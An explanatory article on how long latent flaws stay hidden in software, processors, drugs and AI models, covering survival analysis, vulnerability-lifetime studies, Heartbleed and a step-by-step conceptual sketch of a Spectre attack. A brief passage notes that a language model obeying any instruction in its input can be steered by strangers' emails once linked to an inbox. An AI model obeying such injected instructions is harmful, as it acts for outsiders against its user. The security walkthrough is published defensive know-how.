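# Latent flaws that surface years after release in software, drugs and AI models

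## What is a latent flaw, and how is its discovery time measured?

A latent flaw is a defect or harmful property that a product has at release but that nobody responsible for it yet knows about. Software, medicines and AI models all reach users with such flaws. Heartbleed was a missing check in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. Spectre was a weakness in how processors work, and rofecoxib was a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks. Millions of people used the library, the processors and the drug for years before the danger became public.

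The discovery time of a flaw is the time from its introduction or release to its first known discovery. It is hard to measure because researchers use different dates to calculate it, and flaws that nobody has found yet have no discovery date.

Reliability engineers also use the term "dormant", which is easy to confuse with "latent". The lecture slides of HPI's *Dependable Systems Course* (2014) define a fault as active when it produces an error and dormant when it does not. Whether a fault is latent depends on whether people know about it, so a fault that crashes computers every week is still latent if everyone blames the crashes on something else.

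### Five dates in the life of a flaw

The most detailed records come from software security, where a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, lay out its life as a line with five dates on it:

1. Introduced: a programmer puts the flaw into the code.
2. Found: somebody, friendly or not, discovers it.
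3. Disclosed: the public learns of it.
4. Fix available: the maker publishes a patch, a change that removes the flaw or blocks its use.
5. Fix installed everywhere: the last vulnerable machine has the patch.

A flaw can be fixed before or after it is disclosed. A well-meaning finder usually tells the maker in private and waits a fixed period, commonly 90 days according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's abilities in vulnerability research, so that the maker can release a patch before the details become public. But patches are often late. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports on Python packages in which about 41% of the flaws were fixed only after disclosure, with a median delay of two months. Some makers patch flaws without announcing them, so those flaws have no disclosure date.

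In a hypothetical case, a programmer writes a faulty line of code in January 2015, and the product goes on sale in January 2016. An intelligence agency finds the flaw in January 2019 and keeps it secret. An independent researcher finds it in January 2022 and tells the maker, which publishes the flaw and the patch together that April. The last machine gets the patch in January 2026. The flaw was hidden for three years if measured from release to the agency's discovery, or seven if measured from the writing of the faulty line to the researcher's discovery. Users were exposed for ten years, from release to the last installed patch. Nobody outside the agency can calculate the three-year figure unless the agency's secret leaks.

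Published studies differ in this way. *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, covers 7.5 years of flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) covers the main registry of JavaScript packages. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, studied more than 200 "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's maker) and calculated their average "life expectancy", which Defense Daily reported.

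| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | First code change that contributed to the flaw | Last code change that fixed it | Mean 4.1 years, median 3.0 |
| Ozment and Schechter | Release of the first version with the flaw | Report or first repair, whichever came earlier | Median at least 2.6 years |
| *Original Sin of npm* | Introduction | Public advisory | Median about 5.9 years |
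| RAND, in Defense Daily | First private discovery | Public disclosure | Mean 6.9 years |

RAND's figure covers only the time after somebody has found the flaw and leaves out all the years before that, although it looks like the longest undetected period of the four.

Even under a single definition, the measured discovery time depends on how researchers treat interruptions and which bugs they sample. One Linux flaw entered the code in 2015. About a year later, a programmer removed it while tidying up, without recognising it as a security problem. It came back six months after that with a new feature and got its final fix within a month. Alexopoulos and colleagues count the whole period from 2015 to the final fix, since users who install only critical patches would have missed the accidental repair. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used the same method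 on two samples and got an average of 2.8 years for bugs that Linux developers fixed in 2025 and 2.1 years for all the traceable fixes since 2005.

The dates most important for measuring discovery time are also the hardest to find. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) studied 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks. They could date disclosure for 98% of them, a patch for 15.7% and discovery for 9.6%. Nearly all of those discovery dates were the day one software distributor, Red Hat, heard about the flaw. The open records did not show when flaws were introduced, and the dates when organisations install patches are not public.

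The first known discovery of a flaw may not be the first, because an earlier finder may have kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises this problem with RAND's data, which track how often a flaw becomes public, while critics of government secrecy want to know how often a rival finds it and also keeps it secret. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite earlier work on 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Even after a patch is published, it may protect few people for some time. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of patching, found that the median share of vulnerable machines patched by the time attack code appeared was at most 14% across the flaws studied.

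### The same dates for drugs and AI models

For a drug, the measurement usually starts at approval or first sale. The closest equivalent of a software patch is a new warning on the label or a withdrawal from the market. The last date is when doctors and patients have changed what they do.

A trained AI model consists of weights, which are learned numbers that a computer combines with the user's input to produce an output. Programmers do not write the weights line by line, so there is often no single faulty line from which to measure discovery time, and the measurement has to start from the training run or the release.

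A hosted model is one that users reach over a network while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can correct it for everyone at once, so the fourth and fifth dates are close together. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, copy and alter. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot update the copies people have already downloaded, so the "fix installed everywhere" date may never come.

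A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. The weakness it exploits is in the model from the start, and the first person to write a working jailbreak discovers it.

### Four reasons why discovery comes late

Some mistakes stay hidden because nobody triggers them. Qu describes a bookkeeping error that entered Linux's networking code in August 2006. To trigger it, a developer had to run a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes while the machine was short of memory. The fix came in August 2025.

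Other flaws are of a kind nobody knows about yet. Before Spectre was discovered, a reviewer had no reason to call the affected processors faulty, because they worked as designed.

A harm can also take years to develop. *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* uses the example of AIDS from contaminated blood transfusions, where the delay is the time from the transfusion to the first symptoms. Doctors could watch a patient closely for the entire first year and see nothing wrong.

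Sometimes the flaw stays the same but the way the system is used changes. A language model that obeys any instruction in its input is merely convenient while only its user writes that input. If the same model is connected to an inbox, strangers can also give it instructions by email.

These reasons can overlap. The Linux error from 2006 slowly leaked memory. It can now also indefinitely block the removal of containers (isolated environments for separate programs), which few machines ran in 2006.

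The reasons for late discovery call for different remedies. More of the usual testing finds untriggered mistakes sooner, but it does little to find an unknown kind of flaw, because testers do not know what would count as a failure. A slow harm requires long follow-up, since extra staff cannot shorten an incubation period. When a product's surroundings change, it needs to be tested again, even if the product itself is identical.

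### The discovery rate and the survival curve

Medical statisticians study waiting times, usually the time until a death or a relapse. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes the two quantities they use, which also apply to flaws. The survival curve gives the share of flaws still hidden at each point in time. The hazard, or discovery rate, is the chance per unit of time that somebody finds a still-hidden flaw.

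Reports of new flaws can fall even when the remaining flaws are no harder to find. Suppose a product has 100 flaws, and people find 20 in the first year and 16 in the second. The second year started with only 80 flaws still hidden, so people found 20% of the hidden flaws in each year.

If the rate r never changes, the survival curve has a simple formula:

share still hidden after time t = exp(−rt)

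The formula exp(−rt) for the hidden share comes from cutting the time t into many short steps of length d. In each step people find a fraction rd of the remaining flaws, so the hidden share is multiplied by (1 − rd). After t/d steps it is (1 − rd)^(t/d), which approaches exp(−rt) as the steps get shorter. The average discovery time is then 1/r and the median about 0.693/r, according to *Exponential*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. If r is 0.2 per year, 82% of the flaws are still hidden after one year, 37% after five and 14% after ten. The average discovery time is five years and the median about three and a half.

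If the discovery rate is constant, a flaw's age does not help predict how much longer it will stay hidden. A flaw that has gone unnoticed for ten years is as likely to surface in the next year as it was in its first.

Alexopoulos and colleagues studied real flaws in eleven open-source projects and found that an exponential curve with an average of 1,501 days fits well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of their data. The curve's median is 1,041 days, compared with an actual median of 1,078. However, Ozment and Schechter could not fit an exponential curve to their data for OpenBSD.

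The reasons for late discovery suggest when the assumption of a constant discovery rate should fail. For an unknown kind of flaw, the rate stays near zero until somebody thinks of it, and then jumps. Alexopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that discoveries can come in bursts after a new flaw class, a new tool or a fresh look at a neglected part of the code. For a slow harm, the rate starts near zero and climbs as the first cases appear. The rate also depends on how many people search, for how long and with what skill. Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports do not record this, so a falling rate might only mean that the searchers lost interest.

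### The flaws that nobody has found

Suppose a product comes out with ten flaws and a study of it ends ten years later. By then, people have found six of the flaws, after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 years. The other four are still hidden, so we know only that their discovery times are longer than ten years. This gap in the data is called censoring, and the four flaws are censored at ten years.

The average over the six found flaws is 18 divided by 6, or three years, which is too low. Even if somebody found all four remaining flaws the day after the ten-year study closed, the total would be 18 plus 40, and the average over all ten would be 5.8 years. If the four took 12, 15, 18 and 25 years, the true average would be 8.8. Averaging only the found flaws always gives too low a figure because it leaves out every flaw that takes longer to discover than the study lasts.

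The survival curve makes better use of the same data. The share of flaws still hidden falls to 80% after one year, 70% after two, 60% after three, 50% after five and 40% after six, then stays there until the study ends. Half the flaws had surfaced by year five, whatever happens to the four still hidden at the end. If the discovery rate is constant, dividing the six discoveries by the 58 years that flaws spent hidden under observation gives a rate of about 0.10 per year. The average discovery time is then 9.7 years, more than three times the naive figure. That average could still be far too low if the last four flaws belong to a class that nobody has thought of yet.

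This example makes the problem look easier than it is, because it assumes that somebody knows there are ten flaws. A cancer trial has a list of its patients, including those who are still well when it ends, but nobody has a list of undiscovered flaws. The usual dataset would contain only the six flaws that were found.

Statisticians call this right truncation, and *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* illustrates it with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in that sample only if they died in less than 16 days. For symptoms that began on 31 March, the limit was 5 days. The later patients would seem to have died faster even if the disease had not changed.

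Young bugs are affected in the same way. In Qu's Linux data, bugs from 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average and bugs from 2022 only 0.8 years, but Qu warns that a bug from 2022 could not have lasted ten years by January 2026. Qu considers it fairer to compare the share found within a year, which rose from 0% to 69%. I wouldn't use that to measure progress either, because both percentages are shares of the bugs found so far, and the 2022 figure will fall as longer-lived bugs from that year are found.

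Ozment and Schechter report 2.6 years only as a lower bound on the median discovery time, because they could not know whether people had found every flaw in the original OpenBSD code. Such a bound is weaker for younger products. For example, any flaw found by December 2026 in an AI model released in 2024 will have a discovery time of less than three years from release, even if the model's remaining flaws take much longer to find.

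## How long do security flaws stay hidden in software?

Security flaws found in large open-source programs have usually been there for several years. The best available average is about four years, but averages for individual programs range from two years to almost nine. Two methods of dating the flaws in the same program can give results that differ by more than a factor of three.

The four-year figure comes from Alexopoulos and colleagues, who studied 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++. They started from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of security flaws, and looked for the code change that fixed each flaw. They found the change for 5,914 of the 11,959 entries.

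### Dating a mistake that nobody noticed

The date a flaw was fixed is on record, but the date it was introduced is harder to establish because the programmer was unaware of it at the time. Open-source projects keep a log of every change, and a command called "blame" shows when a given line of code last changed. To estimate when each flaw was introduced, Alexopoulos and colleagues ran this command on the lines that the fix changed or removed. Newly added lines have no history, so for those they used the neighbouring lines. They then averaged the dates, giving more weight to the changes that came up most often.

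Suppose a fix changes ten lines, eight written in March 2012 and two in March 2017. The weighted average dates the mistake to March 2013, even if no programmer changed the code that month.

The team tested the method on 1,171 flaws whose origins developers or researchers had already traced. The estimated lifetimes were on average 117 days too long, against a true average of 1,248 days. Estimates for single flaws were typically off by about two and a half years in either direction. These errors mostly cancel out in a large group, so the margin of error is about 176 days either way for an average over 100 flaws, compared with 395 days for an average over 20.

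The method produced a lifetime for 5,436 of the 5,914 flaws, with large differences between projects.

| Project | Mean lifetime (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (web browser) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg (video and audio) | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux (operating system kernel) | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| QEMU (machine emulator) | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Wireshark (network analysis) | 5.0 | 4.0 |
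| Apache httpd (web server) | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Postgres (database) | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP (programming language) | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| tcpdump (network analysis) | 8.7 | 8.9 |

Linux and the two browsers account for about three quarters of the flaws, which lowers the overall mean to 4.1 years. If every project counts equally, the mean is 5.3 years.

The table doesn't show which projects are most secure, because flaw lifetimes closely follow the average age of a project's code. A young program can't contain an old flaw, and a project that often rewrites its code will delete some flaws before anyone finds them.

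### What the fitted curve implies

The exponential curve from the previous section, with a mean of 1,501 days, gives a discovery rate of 0.24 per year. About 78% of flaws are still hidden after one year, 30% after five years, and 9% after ten. A flaw that is still hidden has a 22% chance of surfacing in the next year, whatever its age.

These figures match the data well. In the records of Alexopoulos and colleagues, 30% of flaws lasted longer than 5.3 years, compared with 28% on the curve. The longest-lived 10% lasted more than 9.6 years, almost exactly the figure on the curve.

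The curve stops fitting the data beyond 5,000 days (almost 14 years). It predicts that 3.6% of the flaws are older than that, but only about 2% of those in the data are. No flaw can be older than the code it is in, so the data had to fall below the curve at some age. This shortfall doesn't mean that very old flaws are easier to find.

The curve also fits some projects better than others. On an exponential curve, the median lifetime is 69% of the mean. It is 77% in Chromium and 79% in Linux, but 96% in OpenSSL, and in tcpdump the median is higher than the mean. Alexopoulos and colleagues consider the curve adequate for single projects too. That seems generous for the smaller ones, and the 22% figure is safer as an average over many programs than as a forecast for one.

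A more serious limitation is that the dataset leaves out flaws nobody has found. Suppose that for each flaw in the dataset there is another that nobody will ever find. The dataset would look the same, but 65% of all flaws would still be hidden after five years, instead of 30%. The 22% chance of discovery applies only to flaws that people will eventually find, and nobody can tell in advance which those are. It would also be too high for old flaws if some flaws in a program are easier to find than others, because people find the easier ones first.

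The lifetimes run until the fix, so they include the time developers needed to write it. This has little effect on the averages, because the median time to create a patch was 34 days in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, a 2025 survival analysis of patching.

### Why are fixed flaws getting older?

The average age of a flaw when it was fixed rose by about 43 days per calendar year. The rise was clear in Chromium, Linux and Apache httpd and weaker in four other projects. The remaining four, including Firefox, showed no particular trend.

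The optimistic explanation for the rising age of discovered flaws is that developers now fix flaws faster than they create them, so fewer new ones are left to find. A Linux developer gave this explanation to the journalist Jonathan Corbet in 2010. The pessimistic explanation is that developers add flaws at least as fast as they fix them, and the flaws being found are older because the code is older.

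Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the two explanations using the shape of the curve. If programmers were creating fewer flaws, young flaws should become scarce among those fixed, and the curve should lose its steep start. They compared the flaws fixed up to 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2020. The curve stayed exponential each time and only its mean grew, so they consider the pessimistic explanation more likely.

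"Pessimistic" may be too strong a word for it, though. If a project's programmers add flaws at a steady pace and other people find the hidden ones at the steady rate calculated above, the flaws being fixed when the project is five years old are 2.0 years old on average. The average is 3.1 years when the project is ten years old, and 4.0 when it is twenty. During the second decade it rises by about 30 days per year, even though neither rate has changed. The measured rise of 43 days per year is not far from what we should expect if software security is neither improving nor getting worse.

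Fixed flaws are younger on average than the code around them, and in Chromium the gap is widening. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that the oldest code may be maturing, so that few flaws remain in it. It could also be that people have stopped searching there. The researchers doubt that people treat old code very differently from even older code, but they have no data on where people search.

### Why fuzzing left no visible mark

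Fuzzing means running a program automatically on huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and watching for crashes. Modern fuzzers also track which parts of the program each input reaches and use this to choose the next inputs. Open-source projects began to use them widely around 2016. That year Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source programs continuously, and developers presented syzkaller, a fuzzer for operating system kernels.

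Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average lifetime of flaws to rise at first, as the new tools cleared out very old flaws, and then fall well below its earlier level, as fuzzers caught new mistakes soon after programmers made them. Fuzzers are best at finding errors in how a program handles memory, so the team compared memory flaws in Linux with all other Linux flaws from 2011 to 2020. The two groups followed much the same trend, and neither showed the expected rise or fall.

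One explanation is that a complex system has to be fuzzed repeatedly. In the Linux code that handles USB devices, a researcher reported a batch of flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, and a separate team then used a new technique to find more in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively. Two of the five longest-lived flaws with a known origin were USB flaws that syzkaller found after about 13 years. If each new technique finds more old flaws, the initial surge never really ends, and it hides any improvement in newer code.

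The data may also leave out many of the bugs that fuzzers find. Developers had fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs found by syzkaller, but most such bugs never get an entry in the vulnerability database, because developers fix some before the next release and the security consequences of others are unclear. The dataset is very likely to miss fuzzers' best results, the mistakes they catch within a week.

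The comparison group also has a problem, because some of these tools find errors other than memory flaws. The result is therefore weak evidence that fuzzing doesn't work. But it does show that the average age of recorded flaws is a poor way to judge a new search tool, since a tool can raise the average by finding old flaws or lower it by finding new ones.

### Other methods give other lifetimes

Five years earlier, Li and Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017) had covered far more projects, with 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects, and used a more cautious method. It dated each flaw by the newest line that the fix changed, which would be March 2017 in the ten-line example above. This gives a lower bound on how long a flaw stayed hidden. For flaws with known origins, the estimate was 347 days too short on average.

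Even so, a third of the flaws were more than three years old. The oldest, in the login system Kerberos, had been there for over 21 years. Li and Paxson found that half of the projects had a median flaw age above 438 days. Most of their projects had only one flaw in the dataset, so small programs affect this figure much more than they affect the four-year average.

Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues got a similar result in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*. Half of the 3,663 flaws they studied, across 1,096 projects, stayed unfixed for at least 511 days. When they checked a sample by hand, only 68% of the code changes their method had linked to a flaw had actually contributed to it.

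Li and Paxson found almost no correlation between a flaw's severity and its lifetime, but the type of flaw did seem to matter. The median lifetime was 230 days for SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a website's input, and 781 days for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

Alexopoulos and colleagues dispute that a flaw's type affects how long it stays hidden. Their pooled data showed differences between types, but these disappeared when Linux, Firefox and Chromium were each examined separately. They concluded that some types are more common in projects where all flaws take longer to find. However, Li and Paxson balanced their data across projects and still found differences. Both results may be right, since the 11 C and C++ projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied include hardly any web applications, where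 SQL injection is common.

#### OpenBSD over 22 years

OpenBSD is the longest-studied case. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla questioned whether searching for flaws improves software, because he could not rule out that people keep finding them at the same rate for years. Ozment and Schechter responded by studying OpenBSD because its developers worked so hard on security. If those efforts made no difference, other projects were unlikely to do better.

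They found 140 flaws reported between 1998 and 2005, and 87 of them were already in the 1998 version. Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. One statistical model fitted the data acceptably, and it implied that people had found about two thirds of the old flaws by 2005. (AI has since uncovered an OpenBSD flaw that was 27 years old.)

Reports should drop somewhat over time even if each remaining flaw's chance of being found stays constant. With a mean time to discovery of 4.1 years, the second half should have about 40% as many reports as the first, and it actually had 48%. OpenBSD was therefore running out of old flaws, which answers Rescorla, but slightly more slowly than a constant rate would predict.

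Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the record to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, counting 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. The number of known flaws per line of code fell in both programs, but in newly written code it fluctuated without a clear trend. They concluded that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code.

Shi and colleagues found median lifetimes of 477 days for flaws in OpenBSD and 308 days for those in Firefox. Alexopoulos and colleagues found a median of 1,082 days for Firefox, three and a half times as long. Much of the gap must come from how the studies dated the flaws. Shi and colleagues used the latest possible start date, counted from the public release, and treated every Firefox flaw from before March 2011 as if it had begun that month.

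They also calculated lifetimes from the earliest possible date, and the choice of date can change the result by years. To fix one OpenBSD flaw, developers deleted a 64-line function. The latest release, a few months old at most, had introduced 63 of those lines, but one came from a version released more than eight years before, so the flaw's calculated age depends on which line is used to date it.

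#### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies cover more software, but their estimates vary. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) compared the registries from which programmers download ready-made packages and found average flaw lifetimes of 847 to 1,473 days. The npm median in the previous section is even higher.

Qu's 2.1-year average comes from 125,183 Linux bugs. The average was about twice as long for the code that connects to vehicle networks, and the oldest bug, a buffer overflow in a networking tool, lasted 20.7 years. It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average* notes that many of these bugs have nothing to do with security. That may explain why the average is less than half the 4.7 years for Linux security flaws, since an ordinary bug often breaks something people notice, while a security flaw can have no noticeable effect until an attacker uses it.

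The lifetimes of ordinary bugs don't follow an exponential curve either. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* gives a median of 0.7 years, with 86.5% of bugs found within five years. An exponential curve with the same mean of 2.1 years would have a median of about 1.5 years, and only 9% of bugs would last beyond five years, compared with the actual 13.5%. Linux developers catch many bugs quickly, but the ones they miss can last a very long time.

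### Heartbleed from start to finish

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, is unusually well documented. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs its history and reports internet scans that began two days after the flaw was disclosed.

The flaw was in a minor feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. OpenSSL never checked that the stated length was true. If it was greater than the real length, the second computer filled the rest of its reply with whatever came next in its memory, up to about 64 kilobytes at a time. That could include passwords or the secret keys that protect a website's traffic. A simple repair made OpenSSL discard any heartbeat whose stated length is greater than its real one.

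The heartbeat feature entered OpenSSL's code on 31 December 2011 and reached users in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014. Google patched its own servers the same day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. On 2 April the Finnish security firm Codenomicon independently found the same flaw and reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre. When the OpenSSL developers learned that two groups had found the flaw, they decided to release the patch, which they published on 7 April.

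Nobody is known to have noticed the flaw for more than two years, until two groups found it within 12 days of each other. If only Google had found it, it might have stayed secret longer. An attacker could also have found it before either group. Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded traffic from four sites and found no attacks from before the announcement, but four sites are a small part of the internet. Attempted attacks began within 24 hours of the announcement and came from almost 700 sources.

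Heartbleed surfaced early by OpenSSL's standards. It was in the code for 828 days before it was fixed, while the average OpenSSL flaw in the data of Alexopoulos and colleagues lasted 2,602 days, or about seven years. Heartbleed is famous because it exposed so many people and was so easy to exploit.

#### Who was exposed, and who patched

No one had counted the vulnerable sites before the announcement, so Durumeric and colleagues estimated afterwards that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular had been vulnerable. For the lower limit, they counted sites that ran affected server software and supported other features introduced in the same OpenSSL version. For the upper limit, they assumed that every site on affected software that still offered the heartbeat feature after the announcement had been vulnerable. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites had been vulnerable.

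All but five of the top 100 sites had the patch within 22 hours, and every site in the top 500 had it within two days. Among the top million, 11.5% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable on 9 April. That share fell quickly for about two weeks, then levelled off, and was still 3.1% on 4 June.

If an attacker had already copied a site's secret key, the owner needed a new key and a new certificate, the digital document that proves a site's identity, as well as the patch. Of the sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% installed the patch within a month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of those that replaced them, about 14% kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

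Three weeks after the announcement, the researchers began notifying the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. They sent the messages in two waves to compare notified operators with those not yet notified. Notification raised patching by 47%, so some of the remaining operators had apparently been unaware of the problem rather than unwilling to fix it.

Patching then slowed. Constantin (2014) reported in June that about 300,000 servers remained vulnerable. Operators had patched almost 300,000 in the first month after the Heartbleed announcement, but only about 9,000 in the most recent one. Almost three years after the announcement, Cluley, in *Heartbleed is not dead. And isn't likely to be any time soon*, still put the number of vulnerable devices above 200,000, and their owners had by then been at risk for longer after the patch than before it.

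The systems still vulnerable to Heartbleed were spread unevenly. In January 2017, Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at (2017), tested the servers behind about 1.5 million Austrian web domains and found so few vulnerable that they barely showed on its graph. Heartbleed had also affected printers, firewalls, security cameras and storage devices, which owners may install and then forget.

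## Why did Spectre go unnoticed for two decades?

Spectre and Meltdown are related flaws in the way processors save time. They went unnoticed for about 22 years because the affected chips gave correct results, and hardly anyone thought that the work a processor throws away could be a security risk. *A CPU Researcher Explains Why It Took 22 Years* (2018) dates the affected Intel chips back to 1995. Researchers found the flaws in 2017 and published them in January 2018. Only about one flaw in 200 would last that long, based on the curve fitted to software flaws in the previous section.

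### How a processor guesses ahead

A processor works much faster than it can fetch data from main memory. One fetch can take several hundred clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor's work. To avoid some of these waits, the processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache.

Programs are full of decisions, such as "if the password is right, open the file". When a decision depends on a value that isn't in the cache, the processor guesses the outcome from how the same decision went before and carries on along the guessed path, which is called speculative execution. If the missing value arrives and shows that the guess was right, the processor keeps the results and has saved time. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, goes back to the decision and takes the other path (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, *Spectre Attacks*, 2018).

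The program never sees the discarded results, but any data the processor fetched on the wrong path stay in the cache. Until 2017, the usual assumption was that wrong guesses didn't affect security because the processor reversed them.

### How a discarded guess gives away a secret

Suppose a program holds a list of 16 public numbers, and a password is stored further along in its memory. Other programs can ask for a number by its position in the list. The program checks that the position is between 1 and 16, so it always refuses a request for item 5,000. An attacker can still use Spectre to read the password:

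1. The attacker asks for valid positions many times, and the processor learns to expect the check to succeed.
2. The attacker pushes the length of the list out of the cache, so that the next check has to wait for main memory.
3. The attacker asks for item 5,000, where the first character of the password happens to be. The processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads the character.
4. Still guessing, the processor runs the program's next instruction, which uses the item to look up an entry in a second table. If the character's code is 83, it fetches entry 83 into the cache.
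5. The length of the list arrives and the check fails. The processor discards its results, but entry 83 stays in the cache.
6. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the table's 256 entries, one for each possible character code. Entry 83 is the fastest, so the code is 83.

The attacker then repeats this for items 5,001, 5,002 and so on. Kocher and colleagues used methods like this to read the entire memory of a test program. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read data from the browser running it. The attack works only if the victim's program contains a suitable series of instructions, but they found usable ones in ordinary Windows system files.

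### How Meltdown differs

Meltdown exploits another time-saving technique, out-of-order execution, in which the processor runs later instructions while earlier ones are still waiting. Ordinary programs aren't allowed to read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. If one tries, the processor stops it with an error. But a vulnerable chip can run the next few instructions with the forbidden value before it deals with the error, as *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains. Those instructions leave a trace in the cache, as in Spectre. Because the kernel can usually reach all of the machine's memory, the attacker can usually read all of it.

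In a Meltdown attack, the attacker's own program reads data that it isn't allowed to read. In a Spectre attack, the attacker tricks another program into revealing data which that program is allowed to read, and this is harder to prevent. According to Communications of the ACM, Meltdown affected most Intel processors and some ARM designs, but apparently none from AMD. Spectre affected chips from all three companies.

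### Several discoveries in one year

Jann Horn, a researcher in Google's Project Zero security team, found both Spectre and Meltdown in April 2017, according to the Taipei Times (2018). Horn (2018) reported them to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June. Kocher and colleagues found Spectre independently and learned of Google's work only after reporting their own. A team at Graz University of Technology in Austria also worked on Meltdown that year. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues) lists authors from two German companies, Cyberus Technology and G DATA.

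At a constant rate of one discovery every 22 years, the chance of another in the nine months between Horn's discovery and the public announcement would be about 3%, so the rate must have risen sharply by 2017.

The Graz team did have a hint. It had already designed KAISER, which hides the operating system kernel's memory from ordinary programs, to stop a less serious attack. When the team noticed that large technology companies were working surprisingly hard to get KAISER into Linux, it concluded that the companies were secretly fixing something much worse. An unexplained fix can therefore help others find the flaw.

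Fogh (2018), in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, offers a broader explanation. Anders Fogh, who worked at G DATA, compares processor research to mapping unknown territory. Researchers all start from the same published map, so they tend to arrive at the same blank spots. Several earlier results led towards Meltdown:

- Around 2005, researchers including Colin Percival showed that an attacker could work out secret encryption keys by timing the cache.
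- In 2013, Hund, Willems and Holz noticed that a processor does much of the work of a forbidden read before refusing it.
- In 2014, Yarom and Falkner published a precise method of timing the cache. Yarom later helped to discover Spectre.
- In 2016, Evtyushkin and colleagues showed that a processor's guesses about decisions leak information.

By the end of 2016, Fogh writes, the Meltdown bug was "surrounded on all sides", although most researchers probably didn't believe it existed.

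Fogh nearly found it. He made the connection to speculative execution around the start of 2017 and proposed a joint project to the Graz researchers in March. They were busy, and everyone, including Fogh, doubted that it would work. He did most of his processor research in his spare time, and he had more free time that summer because his climbing partner was injured. Horn had already reported a successful attempt to read kernel memory when Fogh published his own failed attempt eight weeks later, in late July.

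### Were there earlier warnings?

Security researchers had known for decades that machines leak secrets through side effects. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) describes how, in 1956, British intelligence bugged a telephone in the Egyptian embassy in London and worked out the settings of a cipher machine from its clicks. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described how programs could pass information through shared parts of a computer not meant for communication.

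Some warnings came much closer to Spectre. Hackaday (2018) mentions a paper from the early 1990s about the danger of fetching data into the cache across security boundaries. Percival's work in the mid-2000s discussed the risks of combining speculative execution with caches and other ways of speeding up a processor. In Randal's view, Percival had identified the essential ingredients of Spectre and Meltdown more than a decade early.

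Those warnings didn't include a working attack of this kind, and the design was already well established. Engineers had developed its main techniques between the 1960s and the 1980s, and they measured success by speed. Randal excuses those engineers because nobody then considered cache attacks possible, but argues that modern designers have no such excuse. That is a little harsh on designers working before 2018, who could measure the speed they would lose by guessing less, while the danger was still theoretical.

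### An unknown flaw or an unknown kind of flaw?

Heartbleed was a new instance of a familiar kind of flaw. Programmers already knew that a program should check any length value it receives from an untrusted source, so a careful reviewer who read the relevant code could have noticed the missing check.

Spectre was a new class of flaw. In the example above, the check works correctly, so a reviewer would approve the program. More of the usual processor tests wouldn't have helped either, because they covered only known kinds of flaw.

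The discovery of a new class can also expose many products at once. The Heartbleed patch repaired one library, whereas Kocher and colleagues confirmed Spectre on three generations of Intel processors, on AMD's Ryzen chips and on Samsung and Qualcomm chips used in phones. Competing companies had designed these processors, but all had assumed that discarded work was harmless. A customer who bought from both Intel and AMD, in case one of them had a serious flaw, would have been vulnerable on both. (Adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to mislead an AI model, similarly affect many separately trained models.)

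Once researchers knew about this class of flaw, they quickly found more instances. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) sorted the known attacks by cause and used the gaps in this classification to find six more. It also showed that some attacks still worked on patched machines. In *Fallout* (2019), Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues extracted data through the store buffer, a part of the processor that nobody had examined for such leaks.

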